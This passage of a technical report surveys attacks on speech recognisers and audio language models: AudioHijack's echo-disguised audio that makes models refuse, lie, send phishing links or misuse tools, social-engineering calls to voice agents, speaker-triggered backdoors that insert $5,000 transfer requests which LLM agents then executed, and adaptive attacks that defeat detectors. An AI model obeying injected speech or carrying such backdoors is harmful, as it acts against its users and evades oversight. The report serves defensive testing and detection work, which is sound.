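average over c of −log P(r | x, c)

A universal perturbation works on many recordings, while this one works with many requests about a single recording. The team also looked at the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next word. In failed attacks, the user's request drew attention away from the recording. AudioHijack therefore adds a penalty,

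max(κ − A, 0)

where A is the average attention that the planted answer gives to the recording. The penalty disappears once A reaches the chosen minimum κ.

Most of the benefit comes from training the audio on many requests. Against Voxtral-Mini, an open model from Mistral, audio trained on a single request worked on 18 to 65% of new requests, depending on the misbehaviour. Audio trained on many requests worked on more than 77%, and the attention penalty raised that by only 1 to 14 percentage points.

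The last obstacle is the listener. Adding a perturbation to a recording tends to produce electronic-sounding noise. AudioHijack disguises the change as room echo instead. An echo mixes each moment of sound with delayed copies of earlier moments:

y(n) = Σ_k h(k) x(n − k)

Here x(n − k) is the recording k samples earlier, and h(k) is the strength of that delayed copy. AudioHijack starts with the h of a real room, cuts the recording into frames of about 0.2 seconds, and adjusts h separately for each frame. A penalty keeps the result close to the natural echo, so the altered recording should sound like the original played in a more echoing room.

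### Results on 13 models

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open audio language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They tried to make the models misbehave in six ways: claiming to hear nothing, refusing an ordinary request, stating a falsehood, giving the user a phishing link, adopting a persona, and misusing a tool. Each attack used a 15-second recording, which the team built with 100 sample requests and tested with 100 others.

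The headline average success rate is 79 to 96%, but both ends of that range come from tool misuse, which the team tested on only three of the models. For the other five kinds of misbehaviour, the average across all 13 models was 84 to 94%. The 13,000 trials of those five kinds used only 130 combinations of a model and a planted answer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an altered recording keeps working when the request changes, but weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed in building one from a new recording.

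SpeechGPT was the exception, with success rates of 15 to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its small codebook of 1,000 audio tokens, which gives the search few sounds to choose from. The other two discrete-token models have more than 16,300 tokens each, and the attack worked well on both. The explanation is plausible, but the three models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't confirm it. A developer would have to test whether a smaller codebook protects a model, and whether it makes ordinary speech recognition worse.

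To test tool misuse, the team gave each model four tools for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending an email. The planted answer was either the tool call or a sentence agreeing to carry out the action. A trial counted only if the call had a valid format and the right arguments.

| Action the attacker wanted | Planted answer | Ultravox v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
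|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Tool call | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Search the web | Sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Download a file | Tool call | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Download a file | Sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| List the calendar and email it | Sentence | 95% | 83% | 59% |

Planting the call usually worked better than planting a sentence, probably because it leaves the model no decision to make. For the calendar attack, the team could plant only a sentence, because the email depends on what the calendar lookup returns. Voxtral-Mini's result on that attack was 59% because the model often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email. The attack had no way to reply, so an approval step that the attacker can't control evidently helps.

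The attack also worked under less favourable conditions. Against Voxtral-Mini, it succeeded at least 64% of the time on every kind of misbehaviour with only 20 sample requests, and at least 75% of the time with a 10-second recording. The team also hid a 15-second altered passage in longer recordings to try to make Gemma-3n, the smallest model, claim that it heard nothing. The success rate fell from 97% in a one-minute recording to 58% in a ten-minute one, but altering 30 seconds of the longer recording raised it to 89%. Preparing the audio took between 32 and 107 minutes on two graphics processors. The trials with longer recordings didn't involve tools, and short recordings and randomness in the model's output affected tool misuse more than most other misbehaviour.

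### The trials on commercial services

The team then sent locally made audio to three hosted models, one on Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Stating a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Adopting a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
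| Misusing a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |
| Giving a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |

As with speech recognisers, making a model useless was easier than making it do something specific. The rates of tool misuse are still high enough to worry anyone who uses these models, but they apply under narrower conditions than the word "commercial" suggests.

AudioHijack needs the weights of the target or a closely related model. For Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, Chen and colleagues built the audio using the public version of the same model. Success rates fell for every misbehaviour on Voxtral-Small, even though it differs from Voxtral-Mini only in having a larger language model and uses the same audio encoder. They acknowledge that transfer between model families remains weak, and they did not attack the closed OpenAI and Google models that lead the voice-agent benchmarks.

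For each kind of misbehaviour, the team used 50 trials that had already succeeded on the local model. Selecting recordings this way is realistic, because an attacker can rehearse and keep the best one, but each trial also includes a user's request, which the attacker can't choose. On the local Voxtral-Mini, about 86% of tool attacks succeeded. If the other 14% would also have failed on Mistral's service, the success rate there for an arbitrary request would be about 0.86 × 65%, or 56%. With 50 trials, a rate near one half has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way.

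The researchers sent the audio to the services as files through a programming interface, with tools they had defined. This setup is fairly close to an agent that opens voicemails or summarises uploaded recordings. It doesn't show what would happen in a finished product with its own instructions, permissions and approval steps, and the researchers leave integrated platforms and real devices to future work.

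### Echo, loudspeakers and the press

No one listened to the altered recordings as part of the experiment, so the claim that users wouldn't notice the changes rests on calculated measures. AudioHijack's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was about 29 to 30 dB, compared with 22 to 27 dB for the better of two methods that add noise. But AudioHijack's ratio was calculated against a recording that already had natural echo added, so it leaves out the echo, which is part of what a listener would hear. PESQ, a program that predicts listeners' ratings of speech quality (with a maximum of about 4.5), gave AudioHijack's altered speech 3.16, compared with 2.23 for the same rival method.

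Listeners may well mistake AudioHijack's alterations for natural echo, since people hear echoing recordings every day and a victim has no original to compare. But calculated measures poorly predicted what listeners heard in clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method. Researchers could easily test this by playing people AudioHijack's altered recordings and naturally echoing ones, and asking whether anything sounds wrong.

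The team also did not play the audio through a loudspeaker. Wang and colleagues misread AudioHijack when they list it among attacks that allow for playback and room acoustics. Its artificial echo is meant to deceive listeners, and the training does not prepare the audio for the additional echo of a real room. As with speech recognisers, success with audio files does not reliably predict success in a room. Other attacks may be better suited to playback through the air, since Wang and colleagues also cite work by Sadasivan and colleagues (2026) on manipulating audio language models this way.

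Futurism's coverage went further than the experiment, describing "inaudible sounds" hidden in a video or podcast that could take over a nearby smart speaker and reach the owner's photos and bank accounts. People can hear the altered recording, and the claim is only that they would mistake the change for ordinary echo. The scenario also requires a loudspeaker, and the tools in the experiment gave no access to photos or bank accounts. The signal is not ultrasonic either, because AudioHijack reshapes sound already in the recording. *Sirens' Whisper*, a 2026 paper that Wang and colleagues cite, does use near-ultrasound against speech-driven language models, but to jailbreak them.

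Microsoft replied that the study tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself", according to IEEE Spectrum reporting cited by Futurism. The company added that developers often build such models into applications and that it offers them tools and guidance for adding protection. Mistral did not respond. Microsoft describes the trials accurately and doesn't dispute the results. Its statement includes no measurement of how well the added protection works, so developers who build on these models have to test it themselves. Instructions to the model are unlikely to be enough, since a warning in the prompt did little against most of the attacks.

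### Talking an agent into it

An attacker who can phone an agent may not need crafted audio. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested whether ordinary conversation could manipulate voice agents for a bank, an IT support desk and a delivery company. The attacker, GPT-4o with a synthetic voice, played characters such as an impatient customer or a confused older person and had up to ten turns to reach its goal. A language model then judged from the call transcript whether the attack had succeeded.

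These attacks fall between jailbreaks and injection. The caller speaks to the agent directly, as a user does, but the attack harms the company or the customer the caller impersonates. The team tested seven models. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates when the agent could read customer records directly.

| Caller's goal | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the identity check | 9.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 18.0% (Qwen2-Audio) |
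| Obtain private data | 13.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 27.8% (Qwen2-Audio) |
| Gain extra privileges | 6.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 27.8% (Qwen2-Audio) |
| Plant false instructions or records | 3.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 18.8% (Qwen2-Audio) |
| Use the agent for unrelated tasks | 36.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 71.8% (Qwen2-Audio) |

The text of *Aegis* gives 20.8% as the highest rate for the identity check. That number appears in the results for private data instead, so 18.0% is probably correct.

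The first row is the most relevant to misdirected payments. Even the best model let about one attempt in eleven through, and a caller who fails can ring again. If attempts were independent, a caller with a 9.2% chance each time would succeed at least once in ten calls with a probability of

1 − 0.908¹⁰ = 62%

A real bank might notice repeated failures on one account and lock it. Human attackers did 3 to 5 percentage points better than the synthetic caller at this task on all seven models, so an automated test is likely to understate the risk.

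The other rows need more caution. For every goal except the identity check, the attacker already had valid login details, so the rates apply to a dishonest customer or someone who has stolen a password. The judge's rule for private data covered any disclosure of personal information, whether or not it was the caller's own. The large numbers in the last row include agents that told a joke or answered a general-knowledge question, which wastes money but doesn't transfer any funds.

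The agents' instructions probably raised the rates as well. The agents were told to use the available functions and never to refuse help, although the bank's agent was also told to follow policy strictly. According to its description, the bank's credit-limit tool might approve requests automatically in a test mode. A company with more careful instructions could see lower rates, but an agent told never to turn a customer away would be similar to the ones in this test.

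The sample sizes are also uncertain. Ten attempts by each of five characters would give 50 calls for each model and goal, so every success rate would be a multiple of 2%, but most of the published rates are not. Small differences therefore mean little, including the one- or two-point gap between male and female voices that Li and colleagues interpret as a possible bias. The choice of character also made little difference. Qwen2-Audio's weakness is clearer, because it had the highest rate for every goal. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so a newer agent needs its own test.

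Limiting the agent to database queries stopped the attacks on the identity check and on private data, but callers could still gain privileges and plant false instructions. The team did not try the same attacks in writing, so the results show that callers can manipulate these agents, but not that speech makes it easier.

### From a sound to a completed action

AudioHijack ends with a tool call to a placeholder address, and Aegis uses simulated company records. In their October 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers have not adequately tested attacks that begin with speech and end in an action with real consequences. Separate benchmarks cover noisy audio, jailbreaks, memory and tool use, but few follow an attack from one stage to the next. Of the other experiments in this report, the one by Krčo and colleagues comes close to testing a complete attack, using a tampered recogniser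 and transfers made in a sandbox.

Testers should read results with this gap in mind, because a model that repeats an injected instruction may never act on it. The reverse also happens. *Mind the GAP* (2026), cited by Wang and colleagues, found cases where a language model refused a harmful request in words but still made the forbidden tool call. Wang and colleagues recommend recording each stage separately: what the model received, which instruction it accepted, what it stored, which action it proposed, whether a check allowed the action, and what finally happened. For an audio language model, the most useful record is its complete raw output, including any text before the tool call. AudioHijack places its words in that text, so they may be visible in the output even though no transcript of the recording contains them.

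Attacks have continued to appear since April. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), from July, describes hidden spoken instructions that made multimodal agents bypass security procedures and damage data. It lists several openings for such instructions, which imitate a system alert, claim that the previous task is finished, or imitate the model's own reasoning just before it acts. All of them are meant to keep the model from treating the recorded speech as material to analyse.

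### Building the test set

The simplest test uses plain speech instead of crafted audio. The tester can reuse the harmless request to add a blue lamp to a shopping list, inserting a recording of it into the kinds of voicemails, meetings and videos the agent processes. The user's request should be ordinary, such as asking for a summary. Wang and colleagues report that Hou and colleagues (2025) found that vulnerability varied between models and with the position of the injected speech, so the tester should try the instruction at the beginning, middle and end. Some versions should use the kinds of opening in *Piggybacking on Perception*. An agent that obeys plain speech in a voicemail has already failed, and crafted audio would only make the attack harder for the user to notice.

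If the agent passes and the weights of its model or a closely related one are public, the next step is to test it with crafted audio. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so a capable attacker can start with the same code as the tester. If no such weights are public, only the supplier can run this test, so a buyer should ask for the results.

The tester should compare each altered recording with the original and with the original plus natural echo, using the same requests. Some audio language models call tools when nobody asked them to, as the tests of mishearing showed, and without these comparisons a tester might count such calls as successful attacks. The tester should then run the recordings through the product's own setup, including its instructions, tools, file compression and approval steps. Compression alone does not reliably stop attacks, because some attacks on audio language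 models survive it, according to Wang and colleagues. If the device has an open microphone, the tester also has to play the recordings through a loudspeaker.

The number of different recordings matters more than the number of trials. In an invented example, a tester makes 20 altered recordings and tries each with 50 requests. Eighteen never work, and two succeed with 45 requests each. The average success rate is 9%, but an attacker who rehearses on the same model would send one of the two that work and succeed 90% of the time. The tester should therefore report the best recording's result next to the average, after measuring it again with new requests so that luck doesn't inflate it. If none of 20 recordings works, the 95% upper limit on the share that would work is still about 14%, and that limit applies only to recordings made by the same method.

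An agent with a memory needs one more check, in which the tester plays the altered recording in one session, then starts another with a different request and no recording. If the blue lamp appears on the shopping list in the second session, the agent has stored the outsider's instruction as though it came from the user, and deleting the voicemail won't remove it.

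## Checking a speech model for planted behaviour

An attacker who can tamper with a speech model before delivery doesn't need crafted audio. A recogniser with a backdoor can be accurate for everyone except one person, whose ordinary speech produces a transcript the attacker chose.

### How a model learns an exception

The procedure that trains a recogniser can't check that the transcripts paired with its recordings are true. An attacker who controls some of the pairs can make training minimise two losses at once:

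average over ordinary clips of −log P(W | x) + average over trigger clips of −log P(W′ | x)

Here x is a recording, W is its correct transcript and W′ is the text the attacker wants. Each term is the transcription loss from the crafted-audio attacks, but the attacker adjusts the model's weights instead of the sound. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary speech. The second trains it to output W′ when the recording contains the trigger, which can be anything the model can detect.

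Most earlier experiments used an added sound as the trigger. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) used an inaudible 21 kHz tone. Poisoning less than 1% of the training clips brought the attack's success rate close to 100% on small networks that recognise single words. The attack also worked when a laptop played the tone to a phone, but the phone had to sample sound 44,100 times a second instead of the usual 16,000.

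Everyday sounds avoid that limit, and they can also trigger a backdoor by chance when they occur naturally. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2026) achieved success rates near 100% with such sounds after poisoning 5% of the samples. In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) considered a victim who downloads a set of recorded commands to adapt Whisper to a robot vehicle, unaware that an attacker has poisoned the recordings. They paired sounds such as a car horn with phrases such as "move forward and stop". With 5% of the clips poisoned, the smallest version of Whisper wrote the planted phrase about 90% of the time when the sound came just before or after speech. Its WER on clean speech hardly changed.

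A voice activity detector nearly eliminated the attacks that used the sound of a finger snap or a hydraulic lift. It was much less effective against a car horn straight after speech, where the attack success rate fell from about 90% to 60%.

Audio language models can have backdoors too. *Hidden in the Noise* (2025) reports an average success rate of 88.7% for triggers made of noise. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues used a typewriter click, repeated about once a second, as the trigger. It replaced the transcript with a fixed sentence 99.2% of the time.

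All these triggers require the attacker to get a sound into the victim's audio or wait for it to occur. In *Devil in the Room*, Chen, Xu and colleagues avoided this by using the echo of a particular room as the trigger, but the victim then has to speak in that room.

### A person's voice as the trigger

In October 2026, Krčo and colleagues published a backdoor triggered by one chosen person's natural voice. The attacker needs some recorded speech from the target and access to the model during fine-tuning (further training on new data). The backdoor then activates when the target talks, without further action by the attacker.

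In the first of two training phases, the model learns to tell speakers apart. A recogniser retains information about who is talking even though it doesn't need it. Without this phase, a simple classifier could pick out the target speaker from the encoder's last layer with about 98% accuracy. The first phase makes speaker identity much more prominent. Afterwards, identity explained 72% of the variation along the main axis of the encoder's vectors, compared with less than 1% without the phase.

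In the second phase, the model trains on the target's speech with altered transcripts, mixed with other people's speech and normal transcripts. The team used two minutes of real recordings of the target and 18 minutes generated by a voice-cloning tool, then tested the model on real recordings from other sessions. The success rate on Whisper-medium was 90.2%, but it fell to 72.6% without the cloned speech. Using four or six minutes of real speech instead of two made almost no difference.

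A model can learn to output a fixed phrase when it hears one particular voice without the first training phase, but the backdoor is then easier to notice. With equal amounts of training, the one-phase model had a word error rate of 5.4% on a standard set of audiobook recordings, against 4.2% for the two-phase model, and its backdoor activated more often for other speakers. Copying one late encoder layer from the two-phase model into the one-phase model activated the backdoor on 12 of 16 clips where it had failed. This is good evidence that the altered representation of speaker identity is part of the cause.

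A transcript can't reveal this trigger because it doesn't record the speaker's voice. Suppose two customers ask for their balance, and the log shows a payment request after one of the questions. A reviewer may notice the request, but it looks like something the customer said. The customer's question contains no code word, and the recording contains no strange sound. A voice activity detector would let the trigger through because the trigger is speech. To find the pattern, the reviewer would have to know who was speaking and compare transcripts with recordings across many requests.

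### How reliably it worked

The simplest version replaced everything the target said with "I AM HACKED". The targets were five actors, and the table gives the share of their clips that produced the phrase.

| Target | Whisper-medium, average of three training runs | Whisper-large | Parakeet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judi Dench | 90.2% | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| Michael Sheen | 67.7% | 91.7% | 38.1% |
| Ryan Gosling | 61.5% | 88.7% | 54.6% |
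| Naomi Watts | 53.2% | 70.7% | 74.1% |
| Dev Patel | 49.9% | 96.0% | 80.8% |

The headline figures of 90.2% and 97.0% (for Parakeet, a recogniser from NVIDIA) therefore come from the voice that worked best on those models. They also vary between training runs. The 90.2% has a standard deviation of 14.3 percentage points, which would fit two runs at about 98% and one at 74%. An attacker can work around this variation by training several copies and releasing the best one.

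When the planted behaviour was meant to respond only to Dench's voice, Whisper-medium misfired on 1.7% of other people's clips and Parakeet misfired on none. Voices similar to the target's triggered the behaviour more often. With Watts as the target, Whisper-medium misfired on 10.9% of clips from the 16 speakers with the most similar voices. On Whisper-large, all 22 misfires among people who shared Dench's accent came from two speakers.

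Background noise at 10 dB reduced the backdoor's activation rate on Whisper-medium from 90.2% to 81.4%, and moderate echo reduced it to 83.5%. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies lowered the average to 53.2%, but the standard deviation across three runs was 49 points. A spread that large is possible only if the backdoor almost always worked in one run and almost never in another, so a phone line does not reliably protect against it.

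The backdoor was less selective in audio language models. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B produced the planted phrase for 92.4% of Dench's clips, but also for 19% of the clips in FLEURS, an unrelated public test set, so a routine accuracy test would expose the backdoor.

### Reversed meanings and added payments

Replacing a whole transcript would soon attract attention, so a second version added or removed a "not" instead, which could turn "don't pay Ann Lee" into "do pay Ann Lee". This is harder to learn because the right change depends on the sentence. It succeeded on 35.0% of Dench's suitable clips, or 12.6% without the first training phase. The untampered model scored 3.4% on the same measure, probably because of ordinary errors and mistakes in the reference transcripts, which another recogniser had written. The second version also reduced accuracy for everyone else, raising WER on FLEURS from 6.7% to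 19.7%.

The third version kept the target's words and added a request to transfer $5,000. Whisper-medium added it to 93.2% of Dench's clips and 1.7% of other people's. The team then passed up to 32 of the altered transcripts per training run to agents with access to a simulated bank. Claude Haiku made the transfer for 47.9% of them, GPT-4o for 57.3%, Claude Sonnet for 70.8% and Claude Opus for 82.3%. GPT-4o made the transfer for 94.8% of the transcripts from a tampered Qwen2.5-Omni 3B.

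These rates cover only transcripts that already contained the request. Multiplying the two stages' rates gives a rough rate over everything the target says, which is about 77% (0.932 × 0.823) for Whisper-medium with Opus and about 45% with Haiku.

The paper's abstract gives different figures, 96.9% for adding the request and up to 87.5% for the transfer. These match 31 and 28 out of 32, so they may come from a single batch of transcripts. The results section is the better source because it averages three training runs. *Вы сказали «привет», а ИИ услышал «переведи $5000»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian press account, also uses the results section's figures.

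The agents had little reason to refuse the request, because it reached them as part of the user's own message. A rule against following instructions in emails or web pages would not have covered it. All the payments were simulated, and a bank's limits might have stopped some of them if they had been real.

### What retraining and voice disguise achieved

Krčo and colleagues tested two remedies on backdoors for Patel and Watts. The first was to fine-tune the tampered model on clean recordings with correct transcripts. The table shows how often the backdoor still activated afterwards.

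| Clean data used | Whisper-medium, Patel | Whisper-medium, Watts | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 66.4% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| Unrelated speech (VoxPopuli) | 2.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 45.7% |
| Celebrity speech without the target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 30.2% |
| Celebrity speech with the target | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Retraining worked on Whisper even without recordings of the target, so the attack mainly threatens people who use a downloaded Whisper model unchanged. On Qwen, only data that included the target removed both backdoors. Two voices and two models are too few to show how general this difference is. The team also did not try to build a backdoor that survives retraining, so the zeros were measured only against attacks that were not designed to withstand it.

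The other remedy was voice anonymisation, which disguises the speaker before the audio reaches the model. One method, McAdams, shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps its rhythm and intonation, and it reduced activation to 3–13%. Another, ASR-BN, regenerates the words in a different voice and reduced activation almost to zero.

McAdams and ASR-BN both failed when the attacker prepared for them. After the team added disguised samples of the target's speech to the poisoned training data, activation rose to 74–99% with McAdams and 53–91% with ASR-BN. The results don't show how often the backdoors misfired on other people's disguised speech, so it isn't clear whether they still respond only to the target or partly to the disguise itself.

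### Checks before adopting a model

Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026) recommends finding out where a model's weights came from, comparing the model with the original version, and fine-tuning it on the adopter's own clean audio. It also advises confirming payments through another channel, which limits the damage if all these measures fail.

The team should record who trained the original model, who changed it and what data each used. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, can confirm that the downloaded weights match the publisher's release, but not that the publisher's training was clean. The record should cover each component of an audio language model. When Fortier and colleagues reused a poisoned encoder and trained everything else on clean data, the transcription backdoor disappeared, but a backdoor that made the model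 label speakers as angry still worked 63.5% of the time.

Knowing where a speech model came from matters because inspecting it directly is unreliable. *SpeechGuard* (2026) describes a shortage of defences designed for speech recognition. Even access to the training data may not be enough. Fortier and colleagues tried a standard method that should separate clean samples from poisoned ones, but it mostly separated them by the speaker's gender. Tampering is also cheap. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a researcher who planted a security flaw in a coding model with ten training examples, in about an hour and for less than $100.

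**Comparison on the users' own voices.** A higher error rate on a public test set can be a sign of tampering. Planting the "I AM HACKED" backdoor in Whisper-medium nearly doubled its WER on FLEURS but raised it by only 0.7 percentage points on the audiobook recordings. Legitimate fine-tuning can also make a model worse on unfamiliar speech, so a higher error rate is a reason to investigate, not proof of tampering.

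Finding a backdoor for one voice requires recordings of that voice. The tester should therefore run each user's speech through the new model and a trusted recogniser, starting with people who can approve large payments or whose speech is easy to find online. If a backdoor activates on a share p of a person's clips, and the clips are independent, the chance that n clips all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A test with ten clips has about a 0.1% chance of missing a backdoor that activates half the time, and about a 1.3% chance of missing one that succeeds on 35% of clips. The recordings should have full sound quality even if the agent works by phone, because limiting them to telephone frequencies can hide a backdoor during the test without reliably disabling it in use.

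The results need sorting by speaker, because a backdoor that targets one person can barely change the overall error rate. In a test of 500 users with ten clips each, ruining every clip from one person would affect only 0.2% of the total. Repeated additions, missing text or reversed negatives for one person are more suspicious than the same number of errors spread over many people. The trusted recogniser should come from a different supplier and be built from different original weights, or it could share the fault. Comparing two recognisers can also serve as a detector on live requests.

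Clean data for retraining the model should be recordings the team made and transcribed itself, because Bartolini and colleagues' attack enters through a downloaded fine-tuning set. Recordings of the agent's own users are worth including, given the results on Qwen.

The comparison then has to be run again on the finished model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor in image models that stays inactive until the victim adapts the model using prompt learning, which takes little compute. Before adaptation, the trigger worked 0.1% of the time and most of the poisoned models passed six published defences. After adaptation, it worked close to 99% of the time. Nobody appears to have shown this in a speech recogniser, but the finding means a clean result applies only to the version tested. New users also need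 their own ten clips when they join, because the earlier comparison did not include their voices.

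## Choosing detectors and judging their results

Comparing a new recogniser with a trusted one can expose a backdoor before release, and the same comparison can also catch crafted audio in live requests. It is one of several kinds of detector that a developer could add to an agent. Most of them work because an attacker fits a perturbation closely to one model and one recording, so a small change that wouldn't affect ordinary speech often destroys the planted command.

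A detector gives each recording a suspicion score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary recordings that do. Precision is the share of alarms that come from real attacks. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate, so a supplier's figure for one is of little use without the other.

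AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary recording. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate attacks as less suspicious than ordinary recordings.

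### Comparing a part with the whole

A recogniser should transcribe the first half of a sentence much the same way with or without the second half. Crafted audio often fails this test, because the attacker fitted the perturbation to the complete recording. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) built a detector that transcribes the beginning of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, its AUC was 0.930 on audiobook speech and 0.936 on Mozilla's Common Voice recordings. The team reported that attacks they designed with full knowledge of the detector failed.

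Testing of this kind is called adaptive testing, and it matters because an attacker can usually find out which detector a product uses, or guess. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* repeated the exercise two years later with the opposite result. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an attack that minimises two transcription losses together:

L(x + d, t) + L(first part of x + d, first part of t)

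The attack searches for a sound that is transcribed as the whole command when complete and as the command's opening words when cut. The detector could cut the recording at a random point, so the attack covered cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% at once, which also worked for the points in between. Every clip produced the chosen command and passed the detector. The median peak of the perturbation rose only from 41 to 46 units, on a scale with 65,536 levels.

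The original test contained a warning sign, because Yang and colleagues' own attack sometimes failed even though it had no limit on loudness. An attacker with no such limit could drown out the recording altogether, so an attack that still fails probably contains a mistake. Readers of a supplier's adaptive test can look for the same sign.

### Distorting the audio

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) distorts the whole recording instead of cutting it. It transcribes both the original and the distorted copy, and raises an alarm if the two transcripts differ by too many letters. In one example, DeepSpeech transcribed a crafted clip as "browse to evil dot com". After the samples were rounded to 6 bits, its transcript almost matched the speaker's real sentence, which was about not knowing what somebody meant.

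The team tried five distortions on DeepSpeech and Google's Lingvo, with 100 pairs of ordinary and crafted clips for each attack. Against attackers who ignored the detector, the AUC was between 0.91 and 1.00. The team then attacked DeepSpeech again with a third term in the loss:

c‖d‖² + L(x + d, t) + L(g(x + d), t)

The new term rewards a sound that still produces the command after distortion. The table gives the average peak of the resulting perturbations and the detector's AUC against them. When the attack didn't have to evade a detector, the average peak was 81 units.

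| Distortion | Peak, in units | Peak relative to the speech | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding samples to 6 bits | 215 | −37 dB | 0.11 |
| Lowering and restoring the sampling rate | 342 | −33 dB | 0.31 |
| Filtering high and low frequencies | 92 | −44 dB | 0.45 |
| Linear predictive coding | 500 | −29 dB | 0.94 |
| Linear predictive coding, louder attack | 2,167 | −17 dB | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | −29 dB | 0.97 |
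| Mel inversion, louder attack | 2,461 | −15 dB | 0.48 |

The simple distortions became worse than useless. Linear predictive coding and Mel inversion kept working longer because they rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. Linear predictive coding describes each short stretch of audio as a noise source passing through a model of the vocal tract. Mel inversion reduces the sound to 80 bands of energy, much like Whisper's input, and reconstructs a waveform from them. A perturbation can survive either one only if it changes features that carry the words.

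The detector's 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because at that loudness only 34% of the clips produced the exact command even before distortion, so many of the clips it flagged would have failed anyway. The attack was also hard to get right. A common shortcut for estimating the gradient worked against rounding and filtering but not against the two stronger distortions, so the team had to write versions of those two that let it calculate gradients properly. A tester who had stopped at the shortcut would have reported both as unbreakable.

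Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues recommend Mel inversion because an attacker can defeat it only with clearly audible noise. That protects a user who listens to the recording, but an agent may summarise a noisy voicemail that nobody plays.

Comparing whole transcripts can also miss altered payments. If crafted audio turns "pay Ann Lee fifteen dollars" into "pay Ann Lee fifty dollars" and distortion restores the original, the transcripts differ by three characters out of 27, or 11%. Ordinary recognition errors can easily cause a difference that large, so a threshold low enough to catch this attack would probably raise many false alarms. A better design would turn both transcripts into tool calls and compare the payee and the amount exactly, although none of these experiments tried it.

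### Comparing several recognisers

Different recognisers have different weights and training data, so audio crafted for one should fail on the others. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2018) protected one version of DeepSpeech by running three other recognisers in parallel: a later version of DeepSpeech, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. A classifier detected crafted audio from the similarity between the protected version's transcript and each of the others. It correctly classified 99.88% of 4,800 clips, half of which were crafted, with a false alarm rate of 0.04%.

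Detection accuracy was 99.56% even with the later version of DeepSpeech as the only comparison, so the second recogniser need not be very different, but it does have to be accurate. With Kaldi as the only comparison, detection accuracy fell below 80% because Kaldi made too many mistakes on ordinary speech. The ordinary clips came from clean audiobook recordings, and recognisers probably disagree more often on speech from callers with unfamiliar accents or speech impairments.

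To reduce false alarms, the team compared the words' sounds instead of their spellings. This is sensible for most purposes, but the detector cannot distinguish the name "Lee" from "Leigh".

This detector fails if the recognisers all make the same mistake. That seemed unlikely in 2018, when Zeng and colleagues tried to reproduce *CommanderSong*'s method for fooling Kaldi and DeepSpeech with one clip and their clips fooled only DeepSpeech. They simulated transferable attacks with made-up high similarity scores instead of crafted audio, so they didn't truly test the detector against an adaptive attack.

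Later attacks weaken the assumption that crafted audio fools only the recogniser it was made for. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters a compressed description of the speech and turns it back into sound with a vocoder, a network that generates waveforms. Audio made this way using the small version of Whisper also caused errors in larger and smaller versions, and in two recognisers of a different design. Comparing two recognisers' transcripts can still expose garbled audio, because recognisers that fail will usually produce different nonsense. Zheng and colleagues' clips are a greater concern. They worked on several commercial assistants and probably contained traces of the real command, so two good recognisers could produce the same transcript.

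### Cleaning the audio

A developer can also try to remove the perturbation without deciding whether there is one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, used a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into natural sound in small steps. Their program, AudioPure, first adds random noise to the recording:

x′ = √ā × x + √(1 − ā) × z

Here z is random noise and ā, a number just below 1, sets how much of the recording is kept. The diffusion model then removes noise step by step. In an invented example, ā = 0.9999 adds noise with a typical size of 0.01 to samples that lie between −1 and 1. That is about 330 units on a 16-bit scale, enough to mask a perturbation that peaks at 46.

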